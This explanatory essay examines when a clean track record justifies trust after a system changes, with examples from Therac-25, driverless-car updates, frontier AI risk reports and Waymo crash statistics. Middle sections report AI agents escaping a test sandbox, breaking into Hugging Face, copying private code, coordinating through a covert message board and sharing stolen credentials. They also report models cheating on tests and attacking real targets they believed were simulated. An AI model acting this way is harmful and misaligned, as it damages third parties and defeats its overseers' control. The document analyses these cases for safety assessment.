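*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions Ariane as a case where people wrongly believed that a new environment would be no worse than the old one. They were wrong about one quantity among many, and someone who compared the two rockets only in general terms could easily have missed it.

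### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If it fired that beam without the target in place, the patient received an enormous dose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL reused parts of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out most of the hardware protection and relied on the software instead.

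At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and missed part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target. Operators who typed slowly never triggered the fault, but this one had become fast through practice.

The computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who later investigated the accidents, describe how a physicist in Chicago heard about the Texas overdoses and then found the same fault in a Therac-20. New students there often typed in unusual sequences, and the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week. Once the students had learned the controls, the problem disappeared for months. Nobody had connected the tripping with a software fault that could kill someone on a machine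 without interlocks.

AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software faults, partly on the grounds that testing and use in the field had already reduced them. But the field record was for the software and the interlocks together. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam in one treatment in 10,000, and the interlocks fail to stop one such beam in 1,000. One treatment in ten million then results in an overdose, and a million treatments will probably pass without one. If the manufacturer removes the interlocks, the rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the software is the same.

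The opposite change is much safer. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor works as intended, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed too, so its failure rate cannot be higher than the old rate, even if nobody knows what that was. Some doubt remains because added safety devices occasionally cause accidents themselves.

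### How much of the old record carries over

Salako and colleagues think IEC 61508 is too strict in accepting a proven history only for identical software. A small change can make a system far less reliable, but it rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant evidence, though it is hard to say how much weight it deserves.

Littlewood and colleagues made this precise for a new system that replaces an old one in the same job, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. An assessor states one belief about how reliable the old system was and another about how likely the new system is to be no worse. The method is the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier, which assumes the worst about everything else.

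Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case estimate is that the new system will fail in about 11% of emergencies. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse, because the assessor's beliefs put no limit on how often it would fail in that case, so the worst-case estimate assumes it fails every time.

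A system that bad would soon fail in testing. After ten tests without a failure, the worst-case estimate falls from 11% to 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is just above 0.1%. It then stops improving, because the assessor has expressed no belief that the old system was any better than one failure in 1,000. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 tests of the new one without a failure bring the estimate down to about one in 27,000. Knowledge of the old system therefore still helps, but only after the new one has been tested.

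Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might apply their beliefs about the old system's failure rate unchanged to the new one, then update them with the new test results. But if the old system was bad, the new one may be just good enough to pass the tests while still having serious faults. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 in 100,000, while the shortcut gives about 0.9 in 100,000.

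### An updated driverless car

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a driverless car that receives a major software update. The old version has already driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required in the earlier example, where the assessor began 90% sure that the car met the company's goal. How far the new version has to drive depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car less safe.

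| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. By the same formula, 90% confidence would require about 117 million miles, more than the old version had to drive. This is because the old version's miles are no evidence that the update didn't introduce a fault, and because the assessor no longer has a separate reason to think that the new version meets the company's goal. If such a reason exists, perhaps from inspecting the new software, the assessor should use it as well.

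In this calculation, an extremely long old record can even make the result worse. It shows that the old version was excellent, so the worst case becomes an excellent old version followed by a mediocre new one. An assessor who is 80% sure that the new version is no worse can't rule this out, because the remaining 20% of doubt may apply precisely when the old version was unusually good.

Whether this problem arises depends on why the assessor believes that the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, compare two reasons. In the first, engineers build a replacement from scratch with methods that usually give better results. The replacement will probably be better than a typical old system, but not necessarily than an exceptionally good one. In the second, engineers fix known weaknesses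 in the old system, and an analysis of both designs shows that the new one is safer. The new system should then be safer no matter how good the old one was.

In the second case, a longer record for the old system always helps, but only up to a limit. If the assessor is 95% sure that the change did no harm, the old record can never guarantee more than 95% confidence in an untested new version. The retailer whose supplier replaces the model in month thirteen faces at least this limit. Even 400 million clean conversations with the old model could not make the managers more confident in the new model than they are that the replacement was harmless.

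A record also loses value when conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, so an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 incident-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. They left software updates for later work.

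### The continuity argument

AI companies face a harder version of this problem, because a new model can differ from the last one in ways nobody has listed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, makes the continuity argument in three steps.

1. Earlier models had been in wide use, including for high-stakes work, without showing signs of a harmful goal, so Anthropic's way of training models probably tends not to produce one.
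2. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in its training and abilities. It was therefore unlikely to differ dramatically in its goals.
3. A smaller difference, such as a slightly harmful goal or one that the model pursued only some of the time, would probably have come to light in testing.

Anthropic warned that nobody could use this argument to declare all its future models safe in advance. The argument works only if the company has experience with a similarly trained model that is not much less capable, and if people have looked for serious warning signs in that model and found none. Anthropic added that someone could change a model's goals by sabotaging its training data, even if the rest of the training stayed the same. Besides relying on continuity, it tested Opus 4.6 directly and assessed whether the model could have deceived the testers.

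These conditions resemble the assessor's belief that a new version is no worse, but Anthropic did not put a number on its confidence. With a number, readers could calculate how doubt builds up over several releases. If the company were 95% sure each time that the new model was no worse than the last, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 77% sure after five releases that no model had been worse than the one before it. Evidence from each model's own use and testing can restore some of that confidence, provided the company does not rely on the comparison with the last model instead.

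A newly trained model is also more like a replacement built by similar methods than a repaired copy of the old one. An engineer can list the lines that changed in a repaired program and examine what each one does, but nobody can yet do the same for the differences between two large AI models. The first step of Anthropic's argument is about what its training tends to produce, so it allows for exceptions.

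Two months later, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger. It still counted the argument as some evidence, because it saw continuity in the parts of model development that matter most for alignment, meaning how well a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the argument weakest when a company most needs it. The old record is a good guide to a model that is barely more capable than the last, but such a model poses few new dangers.

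### Best aligned and most dangerous

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, and in the same document rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both can be true because a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, and alignment mainly affects how often it tries.

In a hypothetical example, an older model attempts something harmful in two tasks per million, and 1% of its attempts succeed. Its successor attempts harm in one task per million, but 10% of its attempts succeed because it is better at getting around restrictions. People also trust the successor with three times as many tasks.

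| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Attempts | 200 | 300 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 10% |
| Successful attempts | 2 | 30 |

The better-aligned model does 15 times as much damage even if each success is no worse than before, and more if it also has access to more important systems. Mythos Preview was unusually good at software engineering and hacking, and people used it with less supervision than earlier models. Anthropic also reported that it sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task.

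The company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model. It did not think they posed a significant risk at that model's level of ability, but said the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models. The same precautions can therefore become inadequate as models improve, so their success with one model is limited evidence that they will work for the next.

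### From "very low" to "low"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of its models sabotaging important work as "very low but not negligible". By August, it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations as "low", because of the break-ins described earlier.

The incidents undermine the continuity argument, which assumes that earlier models showed no serious warning signs. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 came before both the February and April reports, but Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote them, so its description of the record was honest but wrong.

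The damage to the argument is limited, however, because its main claim is about coherent harmful goals. Anthropic's later assessment found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were given, and in some cases they had tried to stop the exercise. They did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide their actions. The company did find recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. It had seen milder forms of both before, and concluded that it had underestimated how serious their consequences could be.

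The evidence against hidden goals may therefore still be good, but the evidence that testing would reveal other serious misconduct is much weaker. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. This matters for the third step of the continuity argument, which relies on testing to catch any smaller change for the worse.

### Successors that break the trend

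Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same to a real target. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, the same two models tried to attack an outsider in at most 1% of runs. The newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in both sets of tests, but the results imply very different levels of remaining risk. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so neither figure can be treated as a model's overall failure rate.

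Biased reasoning had generally declined across Anthropic's models since the Claude 4 series, but Mythos 5 seems to have been an outlier. That trend would have led someone to expect too much of Mythos 5, and then too little of its successors if they judged them by it. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the later improvement.

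The models involved in the incidents also made different mistakes. Mythos 5 kept insisting that the internet was a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that it had no permission. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake, but this was partly luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

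A company that had studied only the Opus 4.7 incident might have made the limits of its exercises clearer and considered the problem solved. Clearer limits would not necessarily have helped with a model that did not accept that its target was real. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should catch a successor that repeats a known mistake, but a clean result is weaker evidence that the successor will avoid mistakes no earlier model has made.

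### Short records and unreleased models

AI models also have little time to build up a record of their own. When Anthropic published its risk assessment of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the main model it used for comparison, Opus 4.6, had been public for 61 days, since February 5. By September, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. It released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so in early December that model had been public for less than four weeks.

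Two months of use can still include a vast number of sessions, enough to reveal common faults. But some evidence takes time to appear, however many people use a model. Attackers need time to find its weaknesses, and an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. By the time Anthropic discovered the January break-in, it had released several newer models. A company that waits two months between releases may therefore be relying on a record that still lacks the most important evidence.

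The public also sees only some of the models that companies train. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was heavily using a "Model 2" internally, that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. In November, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

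A developer's track record should include its unreleased models, because the continuity argument depends on what its training methods usually produce. If companies tend to hold back the models that behave worst, the public record will make those methods look safer than they are. One of the four incidents Anthropic found involved its internal research model, and a record limited to released models would have omitted that incident. Companies can also have harmless reasons for keeping a model private. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

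## Changes in ability and use that void the evidence

An old record may no longer count once a company switches to a new model. A company can also void a record while keeping the same model, by giving it longer tasks or more access. Outsiders can void it by getting better tools for attacking the system. The table lists six changes and the premise each one undermines.

| Change | Premise that fails | Why it fails | What survives |
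|---|---|---|---|
| New ability to do harm | Unconditional good conduct | The system may have caused no harm only because it couldn't | Evidence about mistakes on familiar tasks |
| Longer unattended work | Exposure | Each task contains more chances to fail | The failure rate per action, if late actions are no riskier than early ones |
| Wider access | Unconditional good conduct | The system lacked the means before | The record of work that still uses only the old access |
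| Many agents acting together | Same system | A group can do what no member can do alone | Evidence about each agent on its own |
| Uses where nobody can undo a failure | Steady precautions | Nobody can correct an error afterwards | The error rate, if the log includes corrected errors |
| Stronger attackers | Coverage | Everyone who attacked before was weaker | Evidence about accidents and weak attackers |

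### A new ability to do harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. The models escaped and, by July 13, had broken into Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20.

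OpenAI had studied cheating on tests for a decade and says that all of today's leading models do it, but now a model could go much further to cheat. A much weaker model in the same sandbox would have left Hugging Face alone even if it had been just as willing to steal the answers, so its clean record would have shown only that it lacked the ability. OpenAI (2026) concluded that hacking abilities that had seemed theoretical also work in the real world.

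Failed attempts could have shown whether the models had caused no incidents because they were unable to or because they chose not to. On May 8, an agent that could not complete its task offline tried and failed to break out to the internet. By May 26, other agents had succeeded. A count of serious break-ins at other companies would still have been zero at the start of July, but anyone who had studied the attempts would have known that some models were willing to break the rules and were getting better at it.

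Part of the old record is still useful evidence after such a change. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during this test and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI's automated reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Months of safe ChatGPT use are therefore still evidence about the model and its safeguards together, but, like the Therac-20's record with its interlocks, they are little evidence about the model alone.

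Anthropic had faced a similar jump in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in hacking skill, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic relied on more than its earlier models' good record. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, and it then gave access only to selected partners for defensive work.

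### Longer unattended work

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million actions. A task of 100 actions then has a 0.01% chance of an incident, while a task of 100,000 actions has a chance of about 9.5% (1 − 0.999999^100,000). If a company moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the share of its tasks with an incident would rise almost a thousandfold, even though the agent's rate of harm per action had not changed.

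Counting actions instead of tasks solves part of the problem. A million clean tasks of 100 actions each contain 100 million clean actions, so by the rule of three, the failure rate is at most about 3 in 100 million actions. That allows up to a 0.3% chance of failure in a 100,000-action task, assuming the 90,000th action is no riskier than the 90th. That may not be true, because an agent that has been stuck for hours may try things it would not have tried at first. The agent that attempted to break out on May 8 had reasoned for a long time about a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, and OpenAI lists persistence among the causes of the July incident. If an agent looks for forbidden shortcuts only after 1,000 actions have failed, this behavior could not appear in any of the million 100-action tasks.

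Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for a task that an agent would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that this measures difficulty, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged in May that AI companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the figures were about 1.5 hours for public models and three to four hours for internal ones.

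METR's latest update came out on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and that the original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, the best model's time horizon would have grown from 12 hours in February (Opus 4.6) to about 68 hours in early December, though this is an extrapolation.

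An agent that fails to finish a task has not caused an incident, but some agents cheat to avoid failing. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16% of the runs it had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A company that moves from ten-minute jobs to day-long ones should therefore check a sample of the long jobs in full before applying the old failure rate to them.

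### Wider access

If the retailer's managers give their agent access to the customer database, its clean year is no evidence of how it will handle the data. The new access can also make old tasks riskier. Until now, a fraudster who chatted to the agent about a refund could get at most $100. With the database connected, the fraudster could also ask for someone else's address. The record of refund conversations keeps its full value as evidence only if the managers keep the two jobs apart, for example by giving database access to a separate copy of the agent that never talks to customers.

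Adding tools one at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because an agent can combine them. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs. Adding five more raises that to 105, so most of the pairs are new. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attacks that people miss when they assess each weakness separately.

A list of permissions may also understate what an agent can reach. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI had limited the models' network access to a service for installing software packages. The models found a flaw in the service, used it to reach the internet, and found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed. The managers should therefore consider both an agent's permissions and what it could obtain with them when they decide whether its access has changed.

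### Many agents acting together

The agents that broke into Hugging Face helped one another, although OpenAI had not asked them to. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared package service, asking any agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the service as a message board to share what they had discovered, including the information that helped some of them reach the internet on May 26.

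In late June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login and blocked the known flaws. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. One agent later posted 14 Hugging Face login credentials for the others to use.

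OpenAI calls this the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The people who led its incident response had not known how significant the message board was. A reviewer who read only the first agent's transcript might have seen a polite request for a file and looked no further.

Suppose a break-in requires four separate discoveries, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in a trillion chance of making all four, and the chance that any of 1,000 such agents succeeds is one in a billion. If the 1,000 agents share what they find, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them makes any given discovery, and a 16% chance that the group makes all four. Agents working alone would almost certainly have a flawless record, but that record could not be used to estimate the risk from the group.

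A company that connects its agents, or gives them a shared place to write files, has created a new system with almost no track record. The record of single agents still shows how often each makes ordinary mistakes. Agents can also share information for good purposes, and OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents a problem in itself.

### Uses where nobody can undo a failure

A clean log may depend on people correcting errors before they do harm. Suppose the retailer's agent also closes customers' accounts on request, and picks the wrong account once in 50,000 requests. The retailer keeps closed accounts for 30 days, and 98% of the affected customers complain in time to get theirs back. If the managers count only permanent losses, the log shows one incident in 2.5 million requests. If they then start deleting accounts immediately, the rate of permanent losses rises 50-fold, although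 the agent makes no more errors than before. The managers could have predicted this if they had also recorded the errors that staff corrected.

Irreversible uses also remove the chance to learn from a first failure. When an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the retailer loses up to $100 and can fix the fault. If a single failure would ruin the company, the managers need enough evidence before they start. To keep the chance of such a failure below 1% over 10,000 uses, they need a failure rate of about one in a million, and showing that rate takes about three million trials without a failure.

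Much of the damage at Hugging Face was reversible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A Hugging Face employee says in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was in a mode that only simulates the result. It would be risky to count on this next time, since OpenAI had not designed the test to make the models careful with other people's systems. Nobody could undo the copying of private code; they could only trust that every copy was gone.

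### Stronger attackers

When AI becomes better at hacking, the change also affects the track records of systems that contain no AI. People trust old software and old ciphers largely because many skilled attackers have tried to break them and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely those attackers were to succeed.

Suppose an old program has an even chance of containing a certain flaw. Over 20 years, people search it 20,000 times, and each search has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If nobody finds it, the probability that it exists falls only from 50% to 45%. Then people get a new tool that raises the chance to 1 in 100 per search. If the flaw exists, 300 searches with the tool will find it about 95% of the time. If they all find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to about 4%. The new tool quickly makes the old record irrelevant, either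 by finding the flaw or by providing far better evidence that there is none.

Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were decades old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without revealing it. If those tests had been a random sample of ordinary videos, five million clean runs would have put the failure rate below about 6 in 10 million. The failure rate might have been that low for ordinary videos, but an attacker looks for a file that causes a failure.

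The developers of PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates, had an even clearer warning. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that a 2024 security audit found signs of one serious flaw. The developers did not fix it, partly because any fix might break other software and partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In August 2026, after reviews with AI tools, a researcher reported that flaw and a related one. OpenAI and two security companies found them too. The PHP Foundation released emergency fixes on October 21.

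The lack of a known attack had been a reason for delay, but it was a good reason only while attackers' skills stayed the same. Researchers at the security company Wiz said AI had made it substantially easier to turn the decade-old flaw into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive fixes. Sites at these addresses became less safe even if their owners had changed nothing for years.

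Trust in ciphers depends even more on a record of failed attacks, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind the internet's encryption are as hard as they seem. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but did not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

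Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. These ciphers use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had planned to finish the move in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027. The change will protect future messages, but anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could read them if the old cipher fails.

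According to the statement, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is true, but some attempts provide stronger evidence than others. A new cipher that has resisted the strongest AI models for a year might deserve more trust than an old one that has resisted human mathematicians for thirty years. The old cipher's record still shows that an attacker without such models will probably fail, but it becomes less useful as more people gain access to models that can do better than those mathematicians.

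### When tests stop registering improvement

A company has to notice a new ability before it can respond to it. Suppose its test contains 100 tasks, each of which would take a person a day or less. A model that can handle most day-long tasks scores 97, and a model that can handle month-long projects scores 99. The two-point difference could easily be chance, so the company may conclude that little has changed. This can happen when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum.

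METR (2026) noted in January that even its enlarged set of time-horizon tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not complete. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher quoted by Understanding AI called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

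Anthropic's most concrete tests had also stopped capturing improvements by August, as Axios noted. An average over many tests can hide a change too. thezvi points out that the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, or about a month of normal progress. The more important change was on a measure of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, where it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

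The same can happen with public models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's overall index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software, three points below Fable 5.1. Neither the overall score nor the mathematics score is much use to a company that wants to know whether an agent has become better at breaking out of a sandbox.

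After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that people can lose track of "any one dimension that they're actually very capable at" (Forlini). When a test is saturated, a company should treat a new model's ability as unknown rather than assume it hasn't changed. The company can then build harder tests or adopt the precautions it would need if the ability had grown a lot.

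### Smooth growth and sudden harm

One objection is that abilities grow smoothly, so each new model is only slightly more able than the last and makes only a small part of the record obsolete. There is good evidence for smooth growth. Greenblatt (2025) had thought very fast progress was possible in 2025, but had seen no very large jumps by August, as reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

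The evidence for sudden gains comes mostly from individual models. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, and thezvi estimated that the jump from Opus 4.6 equalled several normal releases. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. The estimated time horizon had risen from five hours to 12, while doubling every four months would have taken it to only about eight. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true increase could have been very small or enormous.

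Whether growth looks smooth also depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's chart, a modest improvement in a model could look like a leap in the first range, and a large one could look ordinary in the second.

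On balance, the long-run trend in ability seems fairly smooth, with some models well above it. But even perfectly smooth growth in ability can produce a sudden change in harm. Suppose a break-in requires 20 consecutive steps, each new model is 10 percentage points more likely than the last to succeed at each step, and every model makes 1,000 attempts.

| Model | Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Expected break-ins in 1,000 attempts |
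|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| B | 60% | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| D | 80% | 1.2% | 12 |
| E | 90% | 12% | 122 |

Models A and B will almost certainly have clean records, and model C has a 45% chance of one. Inferring from these records that model D is safe would be a mistake, because D should lead to about 12 break-ins, even though it improved on C by no more than C improved on B. Break-ins appear suddenly because each one requires every step to succeed.

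Smooth growth makes such harm easier to predict, provided people measure the steps. A company that recorded how far each attempt got would see the success rate per step rise from 50% to 60% to 70%, and could calculate what to expect at 80%. If it recorded only completed break-ins, it would have nothing to extrapolate from. The objection is therefore partly right, because slow growth gives people time to react, but that time is useful only if they are watching something that changes before the first disaster.

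Users may also experience smooth progress as a jump. If time horizons double every four months, a retailer that replaces its agent's model once a year gets an eightfold increase all at once. The developer may have seen two or three intermediate models in that time, each with some track record, but the retailer has no experience with any of them.

### Gains in ability that improve safety

A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes, so an old record can overstate the risk as well as understate it. An agent that used to misread one refund request in 1,000 may now misread one in 100,000. Alignment can improve too, as it did with Mythos Preview.

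Better AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, on its own machines. OpenAI says AI also found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

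If training continues to favour skills that are easy to check, however, models may learn to defeat safeguards sooner than they learn to assess them. Newsroom America notes that training has produced the largest gains where a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. A computer can easily check whether a break-in worked, but it is much harder to check whether someone has correctly judged a system to be safe. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

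## When an incident-free history does justify trust

Few records fully meet all six premises, but some come close enough to rely on. The table scores three deployments. The first is Waymo's driverless taxis. The second is a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments, scored as if its first 500 patients had come to no harm. The third is a hypothetical office agent that has run for a year without a known incident and can use a company's email, files, software and bank account.

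| Premise | Driverless taxis | Acne prescriptions | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Ample for injuries, short for deaths | Enough to reveal common errors | Ample for small errors, unknown for disasters |
| Coverage | Good on city streets in five areas | Good, because the AI may treat only milder acne in adults | Poor, because staff can ask for almost anything |
| Steady precautions | Good: Waymo assesses each software release | Review loosens in planned stages | Poor if users switch off approvals |
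| Detection | Good for crashes, weaker for blocked streets | Good at first, weaker once physicians only check a sample | Poor for harm that nobody notices |
| Unconditional good conduct | Good: nothing suggests the cars drive better when watched | Good while the AI can choose only from a short list of drugs | Unknown |
| Same system | Fair: the record mixes many releases | Good until the model changes | Poor: a new model every few months |

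### Driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
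| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is at most about a seventh of the human rate, at 95% confidence. Waymo's record includes about 180 crashes that injured someone, so it is not incident-free. Those crashes make the record more credible because they show that Waymo finds out about its failures and reports them, whereas a record with no crashes over that distance on busy streets would have been suspicious.

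Waymo's comparison with human drivers is careful. It takes the human rates from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo counts its own crashes no matter who was at fault. US regulators require it to report every crash in which an airbag inflates or anyone claims an injury, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

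The comparison still includes only crashes in which a Waymo car makes contact, because the police data are limited in the same way. If a Waymo taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash does not count against Waymo. The human crash rates are also not adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

A passenger in Phoenix therefore has good reason to trust tomorrow's ride, but the record provides little evidence about rides through snow, which is rare in all five areas. It also excludes freeway miles because Waymo has driven too few of them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the taxis' use of pre-mapped urban roads as another limit.

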